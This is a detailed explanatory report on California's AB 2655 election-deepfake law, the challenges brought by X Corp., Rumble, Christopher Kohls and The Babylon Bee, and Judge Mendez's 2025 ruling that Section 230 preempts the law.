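# The lawsuits by X Corp., The Babylon Bee and Rumble against California's AB 2655, the platform law on election deepfakes

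## What did AB 2655 require platforms to do?

California's Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024 (AB 2655) required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive, digitally made or altered media about candidates and election officials. In August 2025, Judge John A. Mendez ruled for the platform companies X Corp. and Rumble, holding that a federal statute overrides the law. California has appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit.

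### The Harris video and the signing

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a conservative YouTuber known as Mr Reagan, posted a parody of Kamala Harris's first presidential campaign ad, which had come out the day before, ABC10 reported. His version kept many of the real visuals but replaced the narration with an AI clone of Harris's voice. The fake Harris calls herself a "diversity hire" who doesn't know "the first thing about running the country". Elon Musk, the owner of X, reposted the video the same day with the caption "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji. Kohls had labelled his own post a parody, but viewers of Musk's repost had to click through to see that (Swenson 2024, *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris*). The repost drew about 130 million views, according to ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*, and Musk clarified two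 days later that the video was satire.

California Governor Gavin Newsom responded on X that manipulating a voice in such an ad "should be illegal" and that he would sign a bill banning it "in a matter of weeks", the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk faces off with Gavin Newsom* reported. On 17 September he signed AB 2655 and two other bills on election media.

Press coverage, including ABC News' *California governor signs laws to crack down on election deepfakes*, tied the signing to that promise. The video may have hurried the bill along but did not inspire it, because the bill came first. Assembly member Marc Berman proposed it in February 2024, and the Assembly passed it on 22 May, according to Plural's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024).

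AB 2655 also did not apply to the election that prompted it, because as an ordinary bill it took effect on 1 January 2025. Skadden's *California Enacts New Laws to Combat AI-Generated Deceptive Election Content* (2024) noted that, of the bills signed that day, only AB 2839 would be in effect for the presidential election. AB 2839 is a companion law that put duties on the people who distribute deceptive election media. The Washington Examiner reported that Newsom posted "I just signed a bill to make this illegal" on the day of the signing and went on to describe a ban on knowingly distributing such material. That ban is in AB 2839. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) cites the post as a sign that the governor thought AB 2655 covered the Harris video, which reads more into the post than its wording supports.

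### Section 230 and preemption

Section 230 is a 1996 federal statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what others post. Under older liability law, a publisher was liable for what it chose to print, while a distributor such as a bookshop was liable only for content it knew or had reason to know about. Two trial court rulings in the 1990s suggested that a website that moderated its users' posts could be liable for them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024). Congress responded by protecting services from liability both for users' posts and for removing objectionable material in good faith.

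Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Section 230 has its own preemption clause, which rules out any lawsuit or liability under a state law "inconsistent with this section". So a state that wants to order a platform to take down a user's post has to explain why the order does not treat the platform as that post's publisher. A platform still has to raise the protection in court, and winning on it can take time. In August 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel held that a company cannot immediately appeal a trial judge's denial of Section 230 immunity (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*).

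### The duties, step by step

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2655* (2024) covered any public website, app, social network, video site, advertising network or search engine with at least one million California users in the preceding 12 months. Its central term, "materially deceptive content", meant audio or visual media digitally created or modified so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". The definition included media made with ordinary editing software as well as AI, but excluded minor changes, such as brightening an image or reducing background noise.

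Platforms had to remove a fake of this kind only if it both showed one of three kinds of people doing or saying something they had not and risked a particular harm.

| Person shown | Further test | Removal window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate | Reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects | 120 days before the election through election day |
| Elections official, in connection with election duties | Reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in the outcome of an election contest | 120 days before the election to the 60th day after it |
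| Elected official, doing or saying something that influences a California election | Reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in the outcome of an election contest | 120 days before the election through election day |

AB 2655's definition of "candidate" covered people running for president, vice president, Congress, the state legislature and statewide offices, but not those running for city or county office. Common Cause, whose California branch ran the group that sponsored the bill, gives a fake of a local mayor taking a bribe just before election day as an example of what the law would catch. But a mayor who was not also running for one of the listed offices would count only as an elected official, so the video would have to undermine confidence in an election's outcome, which it might well not do. Common Cause's other example, a fake of a county elections official appearing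 to admit right after the election that the voting machines were all hacked, fits the text easily.

Someone also had to have reported the content to the platform, and the platform had to know that the content met the law's tests or act with reckless disregard for whether it did.

Each platform had to give California residents an easy way to report content. It had 36 hours to tell the person who made the report what action it had or had not taken. If it determined that the post qualified, it had to remove the post immediately, and no later than 72 hours after the report. After removing a post, it had to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to identify and remove identical or substantially similar copies if it discovered them, or someone alerted it to them, during the removal window.

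The labeling requirement covered much of the deceptive content that the removal requirement did not. It applied to the same three kinds of fakes when people posted them outside the removal window, and to other materially deceptive content in political advertisements or in communications about candidates, voting, ballots, voting machines or the count. For example, it would cover a fake video of a malfunctioning voting machine with no official in it. The reporting condition, the knowledge condition and the 72-hour limit were the same as for removal. The label on a video had to read "This video has been manipulated and is not authentic", and users had to be able to tap it for an explanation. The requirement applied from six months before an election until election day, or until 60 days after it for content about elections officials, voting equipment, the count or the electoral college.

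Candidates, elected officials and elections officials could sue a platform if they had reported content and had either received no reply within 36 hours or disagreed with what the platform did. The act did not limit this right to the person depicted in the fake. The state attorney general, district attorneys and city attorneys could sue without reporting anything first. All plaintiffs had to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They could win a court order to remove the content, label it or fix the reporting process, but not damages. Courts had to give these cases priority on their calendars. The act did not give users a similar right to sue a platform that wrongly took down their posts.

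The law exempted online newspapers and magazines that disclosed that the content was fake, broadcasters that met similar conditions, and satire or parody. Candidates could also post altered media of themselves if they disclosed the manipulation, but a disclosure by anyone else did not qualify for that exemption.

### The Harris video under the law

Suppose AB 2655 had been in force when Musk reposted the Harris video, 102 days before the presidential election, and a Californian had reported the repost that evening. The removal window would have been open since 8 July. Harris would have counted as a candidate because she was running for president, and X would have been a covered platform.

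X's reviewers now have 36 hours to reply to that person. They can easily tell that AI produced much of the audio, that Harris never spoke the words, and that a recording in which a candidate seems to call herself incompetent could plausibly damage her prospects. It is harder to judge whether a reasonable person would think the recording was authentic, and specialists who spoke to the press in July 2024 disagreed. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, thought most people would not believe the voice was Harris's, while Rob Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was certain that most viewers would not assume it was a joke, ABC News reported.

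Within 36 hours, X must tell the person who complained what it has decided so far, even if it has left the post up. If X has determined that the post qualifies, it must remove it within 72 hours. If X decides that the post does not qualify, the person who complained can do nothing more under the act. The attorney general could go to court, and so could Harris if she had filed her own report. If X removes the repost, it must also look for other uploads of the same video, including Kohls's original, which has the word "parody" in its title.

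The act exempted satire and parody, so if the video was either, X could leave it up without a label. But the act defined neither term, and it did not specify whether a reviewer should judge the video alone or together with its caption. The caption could change the answer here, since Kohls disclosed the joke and Musk at first did not. A parody that would fool no reasonable person was never materially deceptive content, so the exemption mattered only for satire or parody that a reasonable person might believe. The act gave reviewers almost no guidance for deciding cases like this one.

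AB 2839 defines materially deceptive content almost identically to AB 2655. At oral argument over AB 2839, California's lawyers declined to say whether the Harris video met the definition and said only that one could argue the point either way, according to X Corp. Under AB 2655, a platform would have had three days to decide.

### What the supporters wanted and what the committees warned

Berman's stated purpose was to restrict deepfakes "meant to prevent voters from voting or to deceive them" (California Assembly Committee on Elections, *AB 2655 (Berman)*, 2024). When Newsom signed the bill, Berman called it a "first-in-the-nation solution" (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content*, 2024). The sponsor, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, argued that the bill was narrow because it covered only provably false content,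 on the largest platforms, for a limited time around elections. The group also said those platforms already had similar duties under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

The legislature's own staff were less confident. In April 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Elections said that a platform would need to know who was a candidate, when each election fell and whether the person had really said the words, and it called platforms' ability to do this accurately at scale "unclear". Because the Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment protects even false statements, the committee said a challenge would probably depend on whether the bill was narrowly tailored to protecting elections. It also noted that each limit that might help the bill survive in court gave platforms one more thing to check, and could leave more deceptive content in circulation.

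Berman's first draft included a clause preserving platforms' existing federal immunities, including those under Section 230. Legislators deleted the clause within weeks, according to *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) by Alliance Defending Freedom, which represents several of the plaintiffs. The brief also quotes the Assembly's Judiciary Committee on the risk that Section 230 would preempt the bill.

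The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the fullest warning, in July 2024. The version it reviewed made platforms liable for deceptive content that they "should know" about, which the committee likened to a negligence standard. That standard was weaker than the one in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 Supreme Court case under which a public official suing for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth. Berman agreed to replace "should know" with the knowledge or reckless disregard condition. He also agreed to drop attorney's fees for winning plaintiffs, a requirement that platforms keep copies of blocked content for five years, wording that might have covered private messages, and a ban on removing fakes that candidates made of themselves and disclosed as fake.

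Supporters had hoped that a law without damages would avoid a conflict with Section 230, but the committee doubted it would. The California Supreme Court, among others, had found that Section 230's immunity can extend to lawsuits that seek only a court order, though the committee thought the question was far from settled nationally. It concluded that the amendments would help, but that a Section 230 challenge was still likely and the bill was also "arguably" vulnerable on free speech grounds. The Senate passed the bill eight weeks later, on 27 August.

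## Who sued, and why did they say the law violated free speech?

### Four lawsuits

Christopher Kohls sued on 17 September 2024, the day Newsom signed the bills, to challenge both AB 2655 and AB 2839 (case 2:24-cv-02527), according to Pollard's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer and fan of the site, also challenged both laws (2:24-cv-02787). X Corp. sued over AB 2655 on 14 November (2:24-cv-03162), and the video platform Rumble sued over the same law later that year (2:24-cv-03315).

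Kohls had immediately asked for an order suspending AB 2839, and Mendez granted it on 2 October. The court then combined several of the cases, adding The Babylon Bee and Rickert to Kohls's action. X's case started before another judge but also moved to Mendez. In March 2025 both sides asked him for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the material facts are not in dispute.

Only X and Rumble could rely on Section 230, because it shields services that host other people's posts. Kohls and The Babylon Bee make their own material. Nobody could have sued them under AB 2655 for posting it, but they objected that the act would push platforms to take it down. They therefore relied on the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fourteenth Amendment's rule against vague laws, and X and Rumble made the same claims.

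The Babylon Bee had some reason to fear that reviewers would misread its jokes. Snopes, a fact-checking site, once consulted 15 sources before concluding that the Bee's article "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg" had no basis in fact, according to Alliance Defending Freedom. Snopes confirmed only later that the article was satire. AB 2655 did not cover text articles like that one, but the Bee also posts videos. Rickert said AB 2655 had kept her from reposting the Harris video and from posting AI-generated images of Donald Trump running from the police.

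### Content and viewpoint

A law that singles out speech because of its subject must pass strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive. The state has to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. AB 2655 applied only to media about candidates, officials and elections, and Alliance Defending Freedom quotes California as telling the district court that the act "regulates on the basis of content and is subject to strict scrutiny". The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether AB 2655 could pass the test.

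The plaintiffs also alleged viewpoint discrimination, which courts treat even more harshly. Platforms had to remove fakes likely to harm a candidate but not fakes likely to help one. Alliance Defending Freedom said, as an example, that the act allowed memes of Trump praying and prohibited memes of Harris in a red communist uniform. The example overstates this asymmetry. Few people would mistake the uniform picture for a real photograph, so the act probably didn't cover it at all. A convincing fake of Trump praying could still have needed a label, because the labeling requirement covered deceptive media in communications about candidates whether or not it harmed them.

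California answered this kind of argument when it defended AB 2839. The California Attorney General's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) argued that the state was not becoming an arbiter of truth, because the law reached only media showing people doing or saying things they "indisputably did not do or say". It also argued that states may punish particular intentional falsehoods that cause particular harms.

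The Supreme Court left some room for regulating lies in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which struck down a ban on lying about military honours but distinguished lies that amount to fraud or defamation. California has difficulty using the fraud exception because fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie and was harmed by it, while AB 2655 applied to any fake "reasonably likely" to hurt a candidate's chances, even if nobody had yet believed it.

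### Editorial choices, labels and prior restraint

X Corp.'s *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) relied heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court said in 2024 that a platform's curated selection of other people's posts is itself protected speech. X bans deceptive media that is likely to cause "widespread confusion on public issues". It also lets users write corrections, called Community Notes, which appear once enough contributors with differing views find them helpful. Rumble removes pornography, racist material and incitement to violence, but it has no rule against political deepfakes as such.

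AB 2655 would have replaced both with the state's policy. According to Alliance Defending Freedom, California conceded that the act "implicates the expressive activity of online platforms", so here too the state could win only if the law passed strict scrutiny.

X's own policy weakens its claim that the act required impossible judgments, because X already asks whether media is "significantly and deceptively altered" and likely to confuse people. But under its own policy, X can choose its deadline and how much error to tolerate, and California can't sue it for a wrong decision.

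The First Amendment also limits the state's power to make people speak. AB 2655's labeling requirement made platforms attach the state's wording to users' posts and add an explanation whose contents the act did not specify. Rumble said it does not label posts because it does not want to express a view about them. The California Attorney General argued that a labeling rule in another law, AB 2839, was valid as applied to the plaintiffs who challenged it. That rule required satirists to label their own work, whereas AB 2655 exempted satire but required platforms to label fakes made by other people.

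X Corp.'s lead argument in its complaint was that AB 2655 created a prior restraint, an order that suppresses speech before a court has finally decided that the Constitution does not protect it. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. X Corp. argued that a post could still be protected speech even if a plaintiff had proved that it met the act's tests, but the rest of the case is about whether that is true. Its stronger point was that nothing in the act stopped a judge from ordering a post down temporarily while a lawsuit continued.

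### Vagueness and the pressure to remove too much

A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves officials free to enforce it as they like. Alliance Defending Freedom objects that the terms "state-of-the-art techniques", "materially deceptive content" and "minor modifications" are vague, as are the tests for whether content is likely to harm a candidate or confidence in an election.

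The phrase "electoral prospects" is the most troublesome. Faked pictures of Trump fleeing the police might put off some voters and rally others to him. To decide whether the pictures hurt his prospects, a reviewer would have to estimate their overall effect on the vote.

California, again defending AB 2839, answered that a reasonable person can tell whether media is digitally made or altered and whether it shows what the law describes. The California Attorney General added that AB 2839 applied only to people who acted knowingly and with malice, which protected anyone who shared a fake by mistake. This is a good answer to Kohls, who knows how he made his video, but a weaker one to a platform, which may not know whether a state assembly candidate ever said the words in a file uploaded by a stranger.

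AB 2655 had its own knowledge requirement, so a platform that had made an honest mistake should have had a good defence, but it would have had to go to court to use it. A candidate could sue a platform for leaving a post up, but nobody could sue it under the act for taking one down, so the safest response to a doubtful report was to remove the post.

Khara Boender of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that opposed the bill, told legislators that copyright law already has this effect. Platforms tend to take material down after a complaint because leaving it up risks liability. X Corp.'s phrase "enormous liability" is too strong for an act that offered no damages. Still, defending one lawsuit could easily cost a platform more than a user's post is worth to it. This incentive to remove posts is the plaintiffs' strongest practical argument, and it holds even if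 the law's definitions are clear enough to survive a legal challenge.

### X's hard cases

X offered several examples besides the Harris video to show how hard platforms' decisions would be. These examples appeared before AB 2655 took effect, so the question is what a platform would have had to do if someone had posted and reported them during the periods the act covered.

The Republican National Committee's "Beat Biden" advertisement, from April 2023, used AI to depict international crises, financial collapse and rising crime in a second Biden term. Its caption disclosed the use of AI, but that would not have exempted the advertisement, because Biden had not posted it himself. X points out that a state senate committee cited the advertisement as an example of AI-generated misinformation, and infers that some of the drafters thought the act covered it. X also admits that the advertisement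 may not show Biden doing or saying anything, in which case the removal requirement did not apply. Since a reasonable person would also be unlikely to mistake a video about the future for an authentic record, this is the easiest of X's examples to decide.

The images of Trump being arrested, which X user Eliot Higgins made with AI in March 2023, are harder to classify. A picture of Trump struggling with the police probably shows him "doing" something he did not do, and it could damage his reputation. As with the Harris video, whether it was satire might depend on how the person posting it presented it.

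In August 2024 the Harris campaign's X account posted a five-second clip of JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president. He says that Democrats like to call Republicans anti-union "and sometimes the shoe fits", but the clip stops just before he adds "but not me and not Donald Trump". The removal requirement probably did not apply, because it covered only things a candidate "did not do or say" and Vance did say the words. But the labeling requirement had no such condition for communications about candidates. A platform would have had to decide whether cutting the sentence short made the video "materially deceptive", and then perhaps tell viewers that real footage of Vance was "not authentic".

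### How heavy was the burden?

X Corp. told the Ninth Circuit that its users publish roughly 170 billion posts a year, including a record 942 million on 5 and 6 November 2024, around the US presidential election. Alliance Defending Freedom says Rumble receives an average of 12,000 hours of new video a day, has no software that can identify materially deceptive content, and uses human reviewers to enforce its rules.

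These figures measure how much the platforms host, which is far more than AB 2655 would have made them review, because the duty to assess a post generally began only when someone reported it. The number of user reports is more relevant. X received about 224 million in the first half of 2024, or 1.2 million a day. But that total covers every kind of complaint from around the world, in a period when India and the European Union held elections, and it does not show how many more reports AB 2655 would have produced.

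X and Rumble also said that at least 866 people would count as "candidates" in the 2026 elections, and Mendez adopted the figure. X Corp. gives the breakdown:

| Group in X's count | Number | Status under AB 2655 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight statewide offices, two candidates each | 16 | Candidates |
| Board of Equalization | 8 | Candidates |
| U.S. House of Representatives | 104 | Candidates |
| State senate | 40 | Candidates |
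| State assembly | 160 | Candidates |
| County clerks | 57 | Elections officials |
| City clerks | 482 | Elections officials |

Only 328 of the 867 people counted are candidates. The other 539 are clerks, whom AB 2655 treated as elections officials. The act protected clerks too, so platforms would still have had to recognise them, but a fake of a clerk had to meet a different test. The candidate count is also too low, because it assumes two candidates for each seat and a primary can have many more.

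The companies also said that AB 2655 might cover several hundred thousand elected officials across the country, since it did not define "elected official". That reading is possible, but the removal requirement covered a fake of an elected official only if it showed the person doing or saying something that influenced a California election. That would rule out nearly all fakes of, say, a mayor in Ohio.

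### Had deepfakes deceived any voters?

To pass strict scrutiny, California had to show that the problem was real. The California Attorney General first cited a robocall from January 2024, in which a fake Joe Biden urged thousands of New Hampshire voters not to vote in the Democratic primary. Other examples included a fake video of Biden announcing a world war and the return of the draft, which led at least one viewer to ask whether it was real, and fake images of Trump embracing the public health official Anthony Fauci, which came from Ron DeSantis's campaign. California's expert witness said research shows that political deepfakes can affect how people see candidates and whether they vote.

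Alliance Defending Freedom replied that neither the state nor its expert had cited "a single instance of actual voter deception anywhere". The state's expert had acknowledged that research on how political deepfakes affect viewers is limited, and that their effects on trust in elections are "understudied". The plaintiffs' expert, Christopher Lucas, said studies find the effects of deepfakes on beliefs and attitudes to be small or statistically insignificant compared with those of false text.

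Asking for a named voter who was deceived is a demanding standard, because people who have been fooled often do not know it. Lucas's evidence is also limited, since a fake video may mislead many people even if it is only about as misleading as a false article. But the evidence does make it harder for California to explain why it singled out digital fakes. The state's best example, the New Hampshire fake, also fits AB 2655 badly, because it reached voters by telephone and the law applied only to online platforms.

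The plaintiffs also argued that California could have protected voters without removing speech. John Ayers, another of their experts, said that comments and crowd-sourced notes are a powerful response to misinformation, while censorship can make the suppressed material more attractive. The plaintiffs pointed to media literacy education and existing laws against defamation and invasion of privacy as other options. California's expert agreed that media literacy helps people spot deepfakes but said that teaching it would take a large investment.

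Corrections may come too late when a fake appears just before an election. X says its fastest notes can appear within an hour of someone proposing them, but contributors with opposing views must first agree, which may be slow in a close race. AB 2655 also left room for delay because it gave platforms up to 72 hours to act, so a fake reported two days before the vote could have stayed up until the polls closed.

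### The same judge on AB 2839

Mendez considered many of these arguments when he ruled on AB 2839, whose tests closely resembled AB 2655's. In October 2024 he issued a preliminary injunction, which suspends a law while a case continues if the challenger is likely to win. He wrote that the law "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". As X Corp. recounts, he found that AB 2839 restricted speech based on its content and went well beyond defamation, because it required no actual harm. He also found that it was not the least restrictive option, since public figures could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement.

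Mendez made the result permanent on 29 August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, had filed a brief defending AB 2839. Mendez held that the law discriminated by viewpoint as well as content, because it punished fakes that hurt candidates but not fakes that flattered them. It also discriminated between speakers, because candidates and broadcasters could post deceptive media with a disclaimer when others could not. He rejected the comparison with fraud because AB 2839 did not require anyone to have relied on the fake or suffered an injury. He also found the law unconstitutionally vague, calling predictions about what harms a candidate's prospects "nebulous and intangible at best".

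Mendez agreed with California that protecting free and fair elections from political deepfakes is a compelling interest, a point Alliance Defending Freedom still disputes in its brief on AB 2655. He ruled against AB 2839 because the state had less restrictive ways to pursue that interest. California did not appeal that ruling.

A federal court in Hawaii also blocked that state's similar law on 30 January 2026, in another suit by The Babylon Bee. According to Alliance Defending Freedom, that court too found that counterspeech was a workable and less restrictive alternative.

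These rulings suggest that AB 2655 would also fail a free speech challenge, but they do not settle the question. Mendez ruled against AB 2655 under Section 230 and did not reach the free speech claims. AB 2655 also differs from AB 2839 in ways that could matter. AB 2839 let anyone who received a deceptive post sue for damages, and it protected satire only if the satirist added a disclaimer. AB 2655 offered no damages and exempted satire outright, so it was less of a threat to people like Kohls. But it interfered with the platforms' own editorial choices and left the first decision about each post to companies that had good reason to remove it. The Ninth Circuit is not bound by either district court and could weigh those differences itself.

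## Why did the judge hold that Section 230 overrides the law?

Mendez heard both sides in Sacramento on 5 August 2025 and ruled on AB 2655 from the bench. He granted summary judgment against the law because Section 230 preempted it, and he denied California's competing motion. Courthouse News Service's *Federal judge rebukes California laws targeting misinformation* (2025) reported that he relied on preemption alone and did not decide the constitutional arguments.

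Mendez gave his reasons aloud at the hearing, and the judgment he signed two weeks later refers back to the hearing instead of repeating them. The quotations from his ruling below come from the plaintiffs' two appeal briefs unless a news report is named. The plaintiffs won, so their briefs emphasize the passages that favor their side.

The hearing also dealt with AB 2839, and some press accounts mixed up the two laws. The Washington Stand's *Federal Judge Strikes Down California's Deepfake Law* (2025) gave AB 2839 the title of AB 2655 and reported that Mendez struck down AB 2839 that day. Spoto (2025), in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, wrote that Mendez preliminarily enjoined AB 2839 "in the same order", but Mendez had done that in October 2024 and only heard argument on AB 2839 on 5 August. His remark that the state "can't create a law that creates this chilling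 effect" was about AB 2839.

### The words of Section 230

Mendez relied on three provisions. Under Section 230(c)(1), no interactive computer service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The statute defines an interactive computer service broadly, as any service or system that gives multiple users access to a computer server.

Section 230(c)(2)(B) protects a service from liability for "any action taken to enable or make available" to others "the technical means to restrict access" to certain material. The text refers to material described in "paragraph (1)", apparently a drafting slip, because that paragraph describes none. X Corp. reads this as referring to the neighbouring clause, (c)(2)(A), which lists obscene, violent, harassing and "otherwise objectionable" material.

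The preemption clause, Section 230(e)(3), lets states enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230. Under an inconsistent state law, however, "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed". The mention of causes of action matters because AB 2655 let plaintiffs seek only court orders. Even if an order to take down a post is not "liability" in the ordinary sense, a lawsuit seeking one is still a cause of action.

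### The three-part test

To apply Section 230(c)(1), Mendez used the test in *Calise v. Meta Platforms*, a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision about scam advertisements on Facebook. The test comes from an earlier case, *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009). Section 230(c)(1) blocks a claim under state law if:

1. the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service;
2. the claim would treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker; and
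3. someone else provided the information at issue.

Nobody disputed that X and Rumble are interactive computer services or that their users supply the posts. Mendez called these points "pretty straightforward". X's lawyer, Joel Kurtzberg, told him there had been "no arguments that we have become a content creator", Courthouse News Service reported. California accepts both points on appeal, according to Alliance Defending Freedom.

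The dispute was about whether AB 2655 treated platforms as publishers. Under *Calise*, a court asks where the legal duty behind a claim comes from and what it requires. If the duty comes from something separate from publishing, such as a contract, Section 230(c)(1) does not apply. If the platform would have to monitor or remove other people's posts to avoid liability, that points towards immunity.

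*Barnes* shows why the source of the duty matters. Cecilia Barnes sued Yahoo for not taking down fake profiles of her that a former boyfriend had posted. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her negligence claim, because removing content is something publishers do. But Yahoo had also promised her it would remove the profiles, and the court held that Section 230 did not bar a claim for breaking that promise.

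Other claims have survived because a company could comply without changing what its users posted. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim that a website had failed to warn a user of a danger, since the site could have given a warning without removing anything. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), it allowed a claim that Snap had designed its product negligently, because the duty to design with reasonable care applied to Snap as a product designer.

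AB 2655 regulated how X and Rumble handled particular posts, not the safety of their products, and the companies had made no promise to California. California's lawyer, Kristin Liska, argued that the law did not apply only to publishers. Mendez was not persuaded, telling her that the law "punishes them for doing something that they're clearly protected" in doing by federal law, according to Courthouse News Service.

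### Removal, labeling and reporting

Mendez then considered the three duties in turn. He started from the description of publishing in *Barnes*, which includes "reviewing, editing, and deciding whether to publish or withdraw from publication" other people's content.

The removal requirement was the easiest to decide. In *Calise*, the Ninth Circuit had called taking down other people's content "quintessential" publishing conduct. AB 2655 allowed lawsuits against platforms that left certain posts up, so Mendez held that it necessarily treated a platform as the publisher "of the content it failed to remove". *Barnes* closely supports this holding. The plaintiff in that case had also told a platform, Yahoo, about fake profiles and asked it to act, and her negligence claim failed even though she said Yahoo knew about them.

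The labeling requirement was a harder question, because a platform could comply and still leave the post up. Mendez reasoned that adding a label is "similar to editing posts because it does transform how content may appear". He compared it with other decisions about the form of content, such as whether to limit advertising on a post. X Corp. adds that four other federal appeals courts treat deciding whether to "alter content" as one of a publisher's traditional functions.

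The ruling on labels relies more on analogy than the ruling on removal does. A platform that adds "This video has been manipulated" puts a statement beside the video without changing it, unlike a newspaper editor who rewrites an author's sentence. Section 230(c)(1) protects a platform from liability for what other people provide, and the label would be the platform's own statement, although the state would have dictated it. The better argument for Mendez's conclusion is that a platform could be sued only because it had shown someone else's video without the label, which makes the claim look like one about how the platform published the video.

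Mendez held that the reporting requirement treated platforms as publishers because it "hinges on the removal and labeling requirements". Its purpose was to start the process that led to removal or labeling, and without those duties platforms would only have had to reply to reports. The reporting requirement looks less like publishing when considered alone, since a platform could build the reporting tool and answer every report without changing any posts.

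### The separate ruling on the reporting tool

Mendez also rejected the reporting requirement on a second ground, Section 230(c)(2)(B). He agreed with the companies that a platform trying to comply would make available "the technical means to restrict access to objectionable content". The state could sue if it thought the tool was inadequate. He held that this "directly contravenes" the immunity in that provision, because AB 2655 required platforms to "create software that filters or screens objectionable material" and made them liable if they did not. He said Congress wanted to remove disincentives to developing such software.

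The ruling is least convincing where it relies on Section 230(c)(2)(B), which most naturally protects a company from lawsuits claiming that its tool blocks too much. In *Zango v. Kaspersky Lab* (2009), for example, the Ninth Circuit used it to protect a security company whose software had blocked another firm's programs. A plaintiff under AB 2655 would have had the opposite complaint, that a platform had not given users a good enough way to report posts.

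The statute protects "any action taken" to provide such a tool. X Corp. argues that building an inadequate tool is still an action, so the state cannot punish a platform for it. That argument may work for a platform whose reporting form is hard to find, but it is weaker for one that never built a form, because that platform has taken no action for the statute to protect. A reporting form also may not restrict access to anything, since the post stays up until the platform decides to remove it.

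### Why no part of the law survived

A court can sometimes strike out the invalid part of a law and keep the rest, but Mendez refused to do this. "No parts of the statute are severable because the entire statute is preempted," he said, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025).

The holding that Section 230 overrides the whole law follows from the judge's rulings on its three duties. Without those duties, AB 2655 would have consisted mostly of definitions, exemptions and rights to sue over duties that no longer existed. If he had upheld the labeling requirement, it would have been harder to decide whether the rest of the law could stand, because platforms could have labeled posts without removing any, and the reporting tool would still have been useful.

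Mendez also said that AB 2655 "imposes the State's preferred content-moderation scheme on covered platforms" and enforces it with the threat of expensive, fast-moving lawsuits. He called this "antithetical" to Section 230, which Congress passed to encourage services to moderate themselves without such threats. He also noted that, before the bill passed, the California Senate Judiciary Committee had expected a Section 230 challenge.

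The argument about Congress's purpose has some force, but on its own it could imply that Section 230 preempts any state law that burdens platforms. Section 230 expressly allows states to enforce laws that are consistent with it, so a burden on a platform is not enough for preemption. Mendez's ruling is stronger where it shows that AB 2655 authorized lawsuits over platforms' decisions about users' posts.

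### Why he granted a permanent injunction

X and Rumble had won on the law, but to get a permanent injunction they also had to show that they would suffer harm that no other remedy could repair, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favoured them.

Mendez found that losing immunity would expose the platforms to lawsuits and "would upend their existing content moderation scheme". He accepted that complying would be "nearly impossible", since platforms could not be expected to know "what a candidate has or has not said". He relied partly on the companies' count of 866 candidates, which wrongly included the clerks. That mistake weakens his finding about the burden but not his ruling on preemption, because a law that covered only ten candidates would still have required platforms to remove certain posts.

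On the public interest, Mendez said that California "cannot violate the Supremacy Clause". He also found that platforms would "censor too much to avoid liability", which would harm their users and the public's access to "an uninhibited marketplace of ideas". This finding resembles one of the plaintiffs' free speech arguments, but he used it only to explain why an injunction was appropriate.

### Whom do the orders protect?

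The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California then issued two orders. The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* is dated 20 August 2025. The *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement*, which Mendez signed on 28 August 2025, made an agreement between the parties binding as a court order.

| | Judgment, 20 August | Stipulated order, 28 August |
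| --- | --- | --- |
| Who obtained it | X and Rumble | Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert |
| Platforms the state may not enforce AB 2655 against | X and Rumble | Any provider of an interactive computer service |
| Officials bound | Attorney general and secretary of state, with their successors and agents | Attorney general and secretary of state, in their official capacities |
| How long it lasts | Permanently, unless a court changes it | Until an appellate court vacates the judgment on AB 2655 |

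The judgment's declaration is broader than its injunction. The declaration states that applying AB 2655 to "any such provider" of an interactive computer service violates Section 230. The injunction forbids officials to enforce any part of the act, but it protects only X and Rumble. An account in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *The Persuasion Lab* (2026) nevertheless says that Mendez "permanently struck down AB 2655 in its entirety" on 20 August. Spoto also reported that the content creators had won summary judgment. Mendez granted the plaintiffs' motion but entered judgment only for X and Rumble, on their Section 230 claims.

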